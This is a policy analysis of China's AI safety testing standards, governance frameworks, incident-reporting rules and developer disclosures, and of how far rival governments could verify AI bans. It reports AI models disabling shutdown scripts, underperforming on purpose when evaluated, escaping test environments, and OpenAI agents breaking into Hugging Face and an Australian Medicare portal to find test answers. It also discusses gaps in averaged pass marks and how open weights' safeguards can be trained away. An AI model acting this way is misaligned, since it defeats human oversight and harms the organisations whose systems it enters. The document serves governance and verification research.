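The current tests are in national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which has been in force since November 1, 2025. The drafters came from about 40 organizations, including Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the standard into English in May 2026. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and CSET mostly chose "safety"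 because the standard mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems.

The letters GB/T mark a recommended standard, so a company doesn't break the law just by departing from it. But the standard's introduction ties it to the CAC's filing procedure, so a company that wants officials to accept its chatbot has a strong reason to comply. CSET says it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

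### The 31 risks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A company must write a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism or obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or occupation | 50 |
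| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

None of the 31 listed risks mentions biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication or escape from human control. Some of these dangers could fit under a broader heading, such as endangering national security or someone's health. A careful company might therefore include a question about nerve agents, but it could leave them out and still meet the standard.

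### Checking the training data

The assessment starts with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, a company checks a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning mainly that it contains one of the first 29 risks, the company can't use the source. After collecting the data, the company checks it again and then filters all of it.

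The company checks two further samples to test whether the filtering worked. People review at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Software scans at least 10 percent of all the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be acceptable. The company does both checks separately for text, images, audio and video.

A dataset of 10 million text documents would still pass if the company's staff found 160 bad documents among the 4,000 they read and its software found 20,000 among a million. Even a perfect score would be little evidence of compliance with a ban on models that can help make pathogens. A virology textbook is neither illegal nor unhealthy in the standard's sense, so the filter would probably leave it in.

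### Testing the answers

To test the model, the company builds three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month. The largest has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer. The third has at least 500 that it should answer even though they touch on sensitive subjects, such as China's political system, ethnic groups and history, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

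The company then draws random samples from the banks:

| What the company measures | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, as judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Acceptable answers, as judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% |

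An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The 90 percent mark applies to the model's output before any other software processes it, so a company can't rely on an output filter to pass. The Chinese test therefore reveals more about the model itself than a foreign engineer could learn from the public product, where filters may catch both the question and the answer.

The company writes the test questions and grades the model's answers itself, or hires someone to do so. The standard also suggests that developers improve the model using a bank of questions known to provoke risky answers, but it includes no instruction to keep those questions out of the final test. If a company used the same questions for both, its score would partly reflect how well the model had learned the test. Officials have some protection against this because they can question the model themselves during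 the filing procedure.

### How much a model can fail and still pass

The 90 percent mark is an average over all 31 risks, and the standard sets no separate mark for any of them. A model could therefore pass even if it gave an unacceptable answer to every question on three risks. If a company spread 1,000 questions as evenly as possible, each risk would get 32 or 33, so the model would fail at most 99 questions on those three. If it answered everything else acceptably, it would score just over 90 percent.

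The refusal test would catch some of these models. It covers the 17 risks in the first two groups, so 300 questions spread evenly would include 17 or 18 on each risk. A model fails if it answers more than 15 questions it should refuse, so one that answered all the questions about separatism would fail. The test doesn't have to cover the other 14 risks, which include endangering people's health.

The gap can be wider for those 14 risks than the even spread suggests. A company needs only 20 questions on each in its bank of 2,000, and a random sample of 1,000 would then include about ten per risk. With only that minimum, a model could fail every question on nine of these risks, answer everything else acceptably, and still pass about 95 percent of the time.

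An average is a reasonable way to measure defamation or bias, where harm grows with the number of bad answers, but it is a poor test for help with weapons, because one complete set of instructions could be enough. If TC260 added biological weapons as a 32nd risk and kept the same pass mark, a model could give dangerous answers to all 31 or 32 questions about them and still score almost 97 percent.

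### What a refusal shows

A model's refusal to answer a dangerous question doesn't show that it is unable to answer. Developers usually train models to refuse by training them further on examples of good behavior, which may leave much of their dangerous knowledge in place.

If a tester asks a model how to make a virus spread more easily and the model refuses, the refusal counts as a success under the Chinese standard, because the company is checking that its chatbot won't say something harmful to a customer. OpenAI was trying to estimate capability when it calculated upper-bound scores for GPT-6 Astra, so it assumed that the model might have been able to answer the questions it refused.

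The Chinese approach would suit a behavior ban on chatbots giving the public weapons advice, if the question bank covered weapons. For a capability ban, testers would need to ask the same questions of a version of the model without safety training, which the standard doesn't require a company to make or test.

This is especially important in China because developers there have increasingly promoted open-weight models, as The Standard reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. TC260 warns in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that users may remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that the developer can't repair every copy.

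The tests also consist of questions and answers, and none requires the model to use a computer to complete a task. A model could therefore earn full marks and still try to copy itself to another server once it had internet access.

### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The standard is based on TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), also known as TC260-003, and keeps its 31 risks and pass marks almost unchanged. It adds checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and rules for models that run on phones and other devices.

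The 2024 document also told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. This warning would interest a verifier, but the 2025 standard omits it.

Removing the warning probably deprived outsiders of very little evidence. It was in chapter 4, and companies had to assess themselves only against chapters 5 to 8, so a company could have ignored it and written the same report. TC260 may have decided that such risks belonged in its separate safety frameworks, or it may have seen no point in keeping an instruction that came with no test.

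TC260-003 was also more specific about the report. For each provision, a company had to state whether it conformed, didn't conform or was exempt, and attach evidence. A company that fell short on some provisions could explain why and conclude that it had partially met the requirements. If a company did the assessment in-house, at least three responsible people, including its legal representative, had to sign the report. The 2025 standard has no equivalent chapter, although the CAC can still ask for all this when a company files. If a treaty ever gave inspectors access to the old reports, they could use the signatures to identify people to interview.

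Neither document requires companies to publish their scores. A company must tell users the purpose and limitations of its service and summarize which models and algorithms it uses. Under the 2025 standard, it should also repeat its assessment after an important update, so companies may hold separate results for versions that share one entry on the CAC's public list. Outsiders can read the testing rules but can't see any company's results. American system cards do include results, though often without the test questions.

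*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) assesses China's generative AI rules more favorably, arguing that they create a foundation for emergency preparedness by establishing government oversight and requiring evaluations before release. This argument has some merit, because companies already submit reports and officials already test models. TC260 could add weapons questions to this system more easily than a country could build one from nothing. So far, however, TC260 has mostly addressed catastrophic risk in documents that don't require testing.

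### The AI Safety Governance Frameworks

TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework each September since 2024. The first version acknowledged that future AI might obtain resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, version 2.0, published in September 2025, described how AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence before seeking power. That version also added a principle of preventing loss of control.

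Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework covers the misuse of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and includes a scheme for grading risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It also gives developers practical advice, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* mentions kill switches and a way to return to an earlier version of a model. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, said on the CAC's website that the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

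Version 3.0 followed on September 14, 2026, and is more specific about misbehaving models. TC260 cites industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled a script meant to shut them down, and of others that noticed they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse. It also describes a model that escaped its test environment and broke into real outside systems to improve its score. This sounds like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, although TC260 names no company. The preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and might advance beyond human control.

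All of this is relevant to bans governments might consider, but none of it binds developers. The CAC's announcement called version 2.0 a technical document. After the release of version 3.0, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson said it sets out recommendations (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026)). The research firm SemiAnalysis found that it imposes no duties linked to a model's capability, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

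The frameworks are public, in Chinese and English, but they don't require companies to publish anything about particular models. Their main value to a foreign government is diplomatic. If the United States proposed a ban on systems that resist being shut down, Chinese negotiators could hardly deny that the danger exists, because their own standards committee has described it.

Version 3.0 also criticizes closed models, such as the leading American ones, because only the developer designs their safeguards and outsiders struggle to audit them. The criticism is fair, but outsiders can't read the Chinese security assessments either.

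### Rules for AI agents

Rules for AI agents deal more directly with what a system does, because agents carry out tasks on a computer. In May 2026 the CAC, together with China's economic planning agency and industry ministry, issued a policy that identifies "operational loss of control" as a risk. The Standard reports that developers must improve their ability to notice, block and recover from improper behavior by agents. This duty is hard to verify, since almost any change could count as an improvement. The Standard mentions no duty to publish test results.

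TC260 has published a 90-page research report on AI agents. It identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two, including one on security testing. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report concentrates on near-term problems such as leaked data and unauthorized use of tools. It also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The report doesn't bind companies or disclose how their agents perform.

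An appendix to Framework 3.0 covers an agent's whole life cycle. The Korean news site OhmyNews compares it to personnel management: an operator gives each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, has a person approve risky actions, and cancels the agent's credentials when it is taken out of service. If operators followed this advice and kept the records, an inspector investigating a breach could trace which agent had acted and who had approved the action. However, the framework is voluntary, and the records would belong to the operator.

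China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told reporters it would be the first of its kind in the world. Concordia belongs to TC260's new AI safety working group, so Tse probably knows the plans well but has an interest in their success. A mandatory standard could require companies to test whether their agents escape from sandboxes, but foreign governments would learn the results only if companies or officials released them.

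### The 2026 ethics reviews

China's new ethics rules can cover models that a company keeps to itself and so doesn't have to file. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued measures that apply to AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to life, health or public order, among other things. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates them in full.

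Universities, research institutes and companies doing this work must set up ethics committees. A project's leader applies to the committee with a description of the algorithms, data sources, testing methods and expected uses, along with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee has 30 days to decide but can take longer for complex cases. One of its six criteria is whether people can control the system and intervene in how it runs. The committee must normally check on approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or stop them.

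The hypothetical Hangzhou company might therefore need its ethics committee's approval before building an in-house model that could do most of an AI researcher's work. The result would depend heavily on judgment, because the company decides whether the project poses an ethical risk and its own committee decides whether that risk is acceptable. The measures contain no weapons test and no capability threshold.

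Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. The current list has three entries:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behavior, emotions or health;
- algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilize society;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

The Hangzhou model might fall under the last entry, but a model that merely contained knowledge of how to make a pathogen would probably fall under none of the entries. Projects can also skip the second review if they already go through a filing procedure that takes ethics into account. This exemption could leave the review of a public chatbot to the CAC, whose standard tests mostly for harmful content.

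These measures bind the institutions they cover, and violators face penalties under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and scientific research. Institutions must use a national platform to register their committees and any projects on the experts' list, and they must report on both every year. The reports go to the government, and the measures don't require anyone to publish them.

The confidential summaries that OES receives under SB 53 are normally more frequent than China's annual reports and deal specifically with catastrophic risk. China's rules cover many more institutions, including universities, but the annual reports could mostly describe routine projects. A rival state cannot read either the summaries or the reports.

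### Reporting incidents

Even before the current standard, China required some AI services to report harmful content. Under deep synthesis rules that took effect in January 2023, a provider that finds illegal or harmful synthetic content must remove it, keep records and report to the CAC and other departments. The report need only be "timely", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). SB 53 gives developers 15 days, which is precise enough for an official to show that a report was late. The Chinese duty also concerns illegal or harmful content, so a model that copied itself to another server might not trigger it.

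The broader National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures of 2025 require organizations to report serious incidents to the authorities. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* notes that these measures don't require public disclosure. US federal law doesn't either, though California will produce its anonymized annual report.

Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, asks whether the public would hear about a Chinese equivalent of the Hugging Face breach. In the American case, the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI published its account. A Chinese victim would also report to the authorities, so Colville considers public disclosure by either the victim or the developer less reliable in China. A foreign victim could presumably disclose the breach itself, and a rival state would then be more likely to hear about it.

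The government also regulates how companies and researchers disclose software flaws. The developer Z.ai used to keep a public list of vulnerabilities that its model GLM-5.3 had found, and said that all of them were already public. Such a list would give foreign analysts some evidence of what the model could do in cyberattacks. Z.ai has since taken the list down, and its website now directs readers to state vulnerability databases for future findings. Foreign analysts may still learn about some of the flaws there, but the government will have more control over what they see and when.

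## What do Chinese developers and institutes publish beyond the mandatory filings?

Like their American competitors, Chinese developers usually publish a technical report or model card with a major release. These documents mostly describe how well the model performs. Chinese research institutes also test models, and some institutes look for dangers that the mandatory filings leave out.

### What the developers report

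In August 2026 Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, warned that its new model GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay, ChinaTechNews reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

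Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives results on 16 benchmarks, three of which concern cyberattacks. One of the three is CyberGym, where a model has to find known vulnerabilities in software. The card compares eight models on it:

| Model | Developer | CyberGym score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 84.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 83.3% |
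| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 78.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 78.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 77.2% |

Z.ai also published its test settings. It ran each of the 1,507 tasks once, with no time limit or web tools, and named the software version it used. Because the weights are public too, anyone with enough hardware can repeat the test, which makes this result easier to check than many in American system cards.

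All eight scores lie within about seven points of each other, so CyberGym is a poor guide to which model is most dangerous. ExploitGym, which Anthropic also uses, tests whether models can produce working attacks, and it shows a much larger gap between Z.ai's two models. With six hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks and GLM-5.2 solved 39. Both use the same base model, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, the further training that follows the main run. A verification regime that watched only for new base models could therefore have missed a more than threefold gain in a dangerous capability.

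The card reports no tests for biological weapons or loss of control. It does include PostTrainBench, which measures how well an AI agent can improve another model by training it further. The score would be relevant to a ban on automated AI research, but Z.ai presents it as an ordinary performance result and sets no threshold for concern. The card also omits the results of the safety evaluations that Z.ai ran during the two-week delay.

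The security company Irregular has since tested GLM-5.3 and found that it still trailed the leading American models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, whereas GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks. In other tests, it repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular had told it not to, a kind of misbehavior that Z.ai's card doesn't mention.

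DeepSeek and Alibaba seem to report little about these dangers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit's expert panel grades AI companies, gave both an F for risk assessment. That category covers tests for dangerous capabilities, trials with human participants and testing by outsiders. Z.ai also got an F, but the panel considered evidence only up to early June, before GLM-5.3 came out. The F is a grade for the whole category, so a company that got one may still have published some relevant tests.

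According to the index, Alibaba discloses more than its peers about misalignment, the part of its reporting closest to loss of control. DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed paper on its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cite that paper in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* when they warn that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still get around a model's safeguards, and that further training can weaken those safeguards. DeepSeek's candor is useful, but R1 dates from January 2025, and the company has released much stronger models since.

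Moonshot is harder to compare with other developers because the index doesn't cover it. Z.ai's card does include cyber scores for Moonshot's Kimi K3, because Z.ai ran some of the tests on competitors' models. A competitor has no reason to hide a rival's dangerous capabilities, but it might put less effort into getting the best performance out of the rival's model than out of its own.

### Open weights

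Chinese developers often publish a model's weights, which can be better evidence than any model card. A foreign laboratory can download them, train the model to stop refusing, and measure what it can do. Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, so this step takes little compute, although running the largest models takes a lot of hardware. Assessments can also be quick. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release. A developer can't withdraw the evidence later, because others will have copies. But no disclosure rule in either country requires a company to publish weights, and a company can stop doing so. Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 in November 2026 without weights or benchmark results, and said it would release the weights after more work on security but gave no date, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un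 hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. Published weights also provide no evidence about models that a company keeps private.

### The commitments of December 2024

Chinese companies have promised to disclose more than this. In December 2024, 17 of them signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, announced by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. They promised to have testers attack their models to find severe threats, be transparent about what frontier models can and can't do, and set up internal bodies responsible for security.

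*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares these promises with the commitments that mostly Western companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Some of the wording is identical. The Chinese text has more on data security and a specific line on open-source models. The Seoul text concentrates on red lines, meaning risks that companies should identify in advance, along with the steps they would take on reaching them. The Seoul text is therefore more useful to a verifier, who needs to know what a company has promised not to do. Zhipu, the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, also signed the Chinese commitments.

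The promises have led to little disclosure about dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had still not published a safety framework. DeepSeek and Z.ai had signed the Chinese commitments about 18 months earlier, and Z.ai had been a signatory to the Seoul commitments for two years. American companies have published frameworks, but the institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

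Singer expected the Chinese commitments to matter partly because the industry alliance that organized them works under the industry ministry's guidance. An earlier pledge that the alliance helped write became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The transparency promise could become a legal duty in the same way. But that duty might still be to report to officials, as with the existing filings, in which case foreign governments would learn no more than they do now.

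### CAICT's anonymous results

CAICT also tests models itself. In July 2025 it released safety and security evaluations of 15 models, apparently focused on models that write code. Nine belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family, four to Zhipu's GLM family and two to DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of a newsletter by the political scientist Jeff Ding, summarizes the ratings:

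| Risk level | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

CAICT graded models it did not develop, and it was willing to rate two Chinese models high-risk. However, it anonymized most of its results, and the published totals don't show which two of the 15 models got that rating. A random pair would include at least one Qwen model about 86 percent of the time, but only because most of the models in the sample are Alibaba's.

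Because the models are anonymous, a foreign laboratory also can't download the high-risk ones and repeat the tests, or find out whether the developers later fixed the problems. If CAICT had made a mistake or gone easy on a favored company, outsiders couldn't tell. Like the filings, though, the results would make it harder for Beijing to deny that it knew of a dangerous model.

Some of CAICT's other findings have the same problem. It reported that attempts to provoke harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model had raised the rate of such output by 200 percent, but it didn't name the model. The figure is also hard to interpret without the starting rate, because a 200 percent rise could be from 1 to 3 percent or from 30 to 90 percent.

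When CAICT does name a model, its finding may have little relevance to a prohibition. For example, CAICT worked with the financial technology company Ant Group and found that 6 percent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of content security risk.

Researchers at Peking University found that a short phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree could make R1 reason endlessly. ChinAI gives both the model's name and the phrase, so anyone with R1's weights can test the finding in an afternoon. This makes it much more useful than a result that doesn't name the model. The flaw itself matters little to a verifier, but researchers could report a forbidden behavior in the same way, as long as publishing the prompt wasn't dangerous.

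For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publicize the results afterward. The tests include security tests for coding models and AI agents, and an assessment of how autonomously AI writes code. Certificates would presumably name the models that earned them, which would partly solve the anonymity problem. But registration is voluntary, so a developer with a worrying model could choose not to register it.

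### Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 that addresses the dangers governments are most likely to ban. The second version, published a year later, defines red lines, which are outcomes developers must not allow, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. The lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

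The laboratory also tests models against the framework. Concordia ran the biological and chemical evaluation for the first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). An updated edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers five kinds of risk and adds 17 difficult scenarios to a test of whether models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. It also describes a method for patching vulnerabilities automatically by setting an attacking team against a defending team.

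These reports are much more relevant to a capability ban than TC260's 31 content risks, and the laboratory publishes them in English. Other institutes do similar work. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, proposes its own way of evaluating frontier risks. But an institute's report shows only what its testers managed to get out of the models they chose. A foreign government can't learn from it what the developers found in their own tests or which models the developers haven't released.

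In November 2026 Concordia and Z.ai published the framework for open-weight models by Tse and colleagues. It gives Z.ai something closer to a public safety policy than it had when the Future of Life Institute graded it, although the text makes recommendations to developers in general and doesn't bind Z.ai. It sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can publish the weights with ordinary precautions, because even a maliciously altered copy would pose an acceptable risk.
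- **Yellow:** the developer should release the model in stages, or only to approved users.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend or postpone the release.

Tse and colleagues recommend that, before publishing a model's weights, developers test what it can do after someone has tried to strip out its safeguards. This would give a verifier an estimate of the model's underlying abilities, which the Chinese security standard doesn't provide. Tse and colleagues also want independent auditors to have full access to the weights, and model cards to disclose whether a developer monitors a model's whole chain of reasoning or only its final answer.

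The thresholds would be hard to use in a treaty. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgment that weighs the model's capabilities, the people who might misuse it and the settings where they would run it against society's ability to withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be above the threshold one year and below it the next if hospitals and software companies improved their defenses. This is a sensible way to decide on a release, but two rival governments could easily disagree about the answer. The zones also concern a model's release more than its existence, so a company could suspend the release of a red-zone model, as the framework advises, and still possess a model that a capability ban forbids.

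### Comparing developers in both countries

Two indexes compare Chinese and American developers directly. For the AI Safety Index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Future of Life Institute averaged their grades. These are the overall results and three of the categories:

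| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
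| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The four highest-ranked companies are American, and the top three lead the Chinese companies by too much for the reviewers' preferences to explain. But Z.ai and Alibaba both ranked above xAI, and the French company Mistral came last. The size of the gap between American and Chinese companies therefore depends heavily on which American company is compared.

The index measures several things besides disclosure. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing measure whether a company has joined a voluntary scheme or statement, such as the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments or the institute's own survey. None of the five is a Chinese initiative, which puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage that has little to do with how much they publish about their models. Chinese law, however, helps Z.ai and Alibaba. Both got a D- for safety frameworks without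 having published one, and the institute explains that their ratings largely reflect China's regulations. They would probably score lower if the index counted only voluntary publication.

The institute can't verify what companies report, so it has to assume that official documents are truthful. A company that lied convincingly about its tests could earn a better grade than one that admitted it hadn't run any.

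The other index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), comes from researchers mostly at American universities. It gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about building, testing and distributing their main model. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before, but part of the fall is because the researchers changed many of the indicators, which made the test harder.

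DeepSeek and Alibaba did better relative to the American companies in the transparency index than in the AI Safety Index. Both were in a middle group with Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta that averaged 36, while xAI scored 14. A post on the programming site DEV Community, *Do know about the AI transparency index*, gives DeepSeek's score as 32 and Alibaba's as 26. Those scores are consistent with the average of 30 that Wan and colleagues report for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, three influential developers that publish their models' weights but disclose fairly little about how they made them.

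The Transparency Index gives developers points for documentation, regardless of what it reveals. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, although few people would expect IBM to have the most dangerous model. A developer can earn many of the points by describing where its training data came from and how it processed the data, which would rarely help to verify a ban.

Some of the other indicators would help a verifier a good deal. Nine concern computing power, and a verifier accounting for a country's chips would want to know how many each model needed and for how long. Energy use would help check those figures. Companies are especially secretive about training compute, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* lists Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI among ten companies that disclose none of the key information about environmental impact, including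 energy use.

Both indexes also reward companies for cooperating with the people who compile them. Companies that wrote their own reports for the Transparency Index scored considerably higher. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't write reports, so the researchers gathered the information themselves, as they did for Anthropic. Z.ai answered the survey for the AI Safety Index, but Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't.

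The scores also go out of date quickly. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 and the American models Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3 among those the Transparency Index covers. All four companies have since released more capable models, and a developer that was open about an old model may have said much less about its successor, as Z.ai did when it launched GLM-5.4.

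## How much would each regime show about a specific prohibition?

A high transparency score does not tell a foreign government whether a company has broken a particular ban. Suppose the United States and China had agreed on four bans, and an analyst in each capital had to judge the other country's compliance from what it discloses:

- no model that materially helps create novel biological weapons;
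- no AI system that enters outside computers without authorization;
- no AI companions for minors;
- no AI control over nuclear launch.

The analysts can read everything public, try products that anyone can buy and download any published model weights. Neither can see a regulator's files or visit the other country's data centers.

Experts have proposed rules in all four areas. Participants in a 2025 roundtable raised red lines on biological weapons, cyberattacks, children's safety and military escalation, among others, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026).

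### The wording of the red lines

The wording of the weapons ban draws on the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that includes leading Chinese and Western scientists. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), participants proposed that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". The Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao attended the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

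The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives a similar example but would prohibit only deploying such systems. A company that built one and kept it in-house would break the IDAIS rule but might comply with the Global Call's version. The campaign doesn't endorse any particular wording and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

Neither proposal clearly bans an ordinary break-in, such as an agent getting into a government statistics website and doing little damage. The IDAIS line on cyberattacks covers systems that can cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm on their own. The Global Call's example concerns the uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. The second ban therefore follows the World Economic Forum (2025), which simply lists "breaking into computer systems" among the things AI must not do.

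### Help with novel biological weapons

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold and OpenAI's Critical level in biology come closest to this ban because both concern new threats. The analyst in Beijing would read that neither company's latest model has crossed the company's threshold.

The IDAIS wording doesn't include the word "novel", so it would arguably cover help with known weapons too. The analyst could then cite as admissions the companies' precautionary decisions to treat their models as able to give such help. If the ban covers only novel weapons, she has only the companies' two denials.

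IDAIS wanted developers to bear the burden of proof. Its later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would have them demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. That would help the analyst only if the authorities shared the demonstration.

She would also have to worry about models without system cards. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that an internal research prototype, more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The company never intended to release it. Outsiders apparently learned about the prototype because of the attack, but a model can contain extensive knowledge of pathogens without doing anything that draws attention.

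The analyst in Washington would have much less to read. Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3 reports no biology tests, and DeepSeek and Alibaba seem to publish little about dangerous capabilities. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) treats TC260's standards as part of a growing agreement on testing for extreme dangers before release. This seems too generous, since the standard companies use for their filings doesn't require any questions about weapons.

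However, because GLM-5.3's weights are published, the American analyst could ask a government laboratory to test the model with its refusals trained away. Biologists could then judge whether the answers contained anything new and useful to an expert. The result would not depend on Z.ai's honesty. A laboratory in Beijing can't do the same with Opus 5.5, because Anthropic keeps the weights secret.

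A test that found no prohibited capability would still leave some doubt, since better training or prompting might have brought out more of the model's ability. If a test showed that GLM-5.3 could design a new pathogen, the evidence would be convincing, but everyone who had downloaded the model would already have the same help. The method also fails for models whose weights are private, as GLM-5.4's were at its launch.

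### Two break-ins in 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into outside computers at least twice in the summer of 2026, while the company was testing models internally. In June, an agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In July, agents looking for the answers to a test entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

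| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the break-in | July 11 | June 18 |
| OpenAI knew its agents had done it | By July 21 | By August 12 |
| First report to a government | By July 16, from Hugging Face to law enforcement | September 10, from OpenAI to the Australian agency |
| First public disclosure | July 16, by Hugging Face | Around September 24, by Australia's prime minister |
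| Days from break-in to public disclosure | 5 | About 98 |
| Would SB 53 have required a report? | No, according to California | Probably not |

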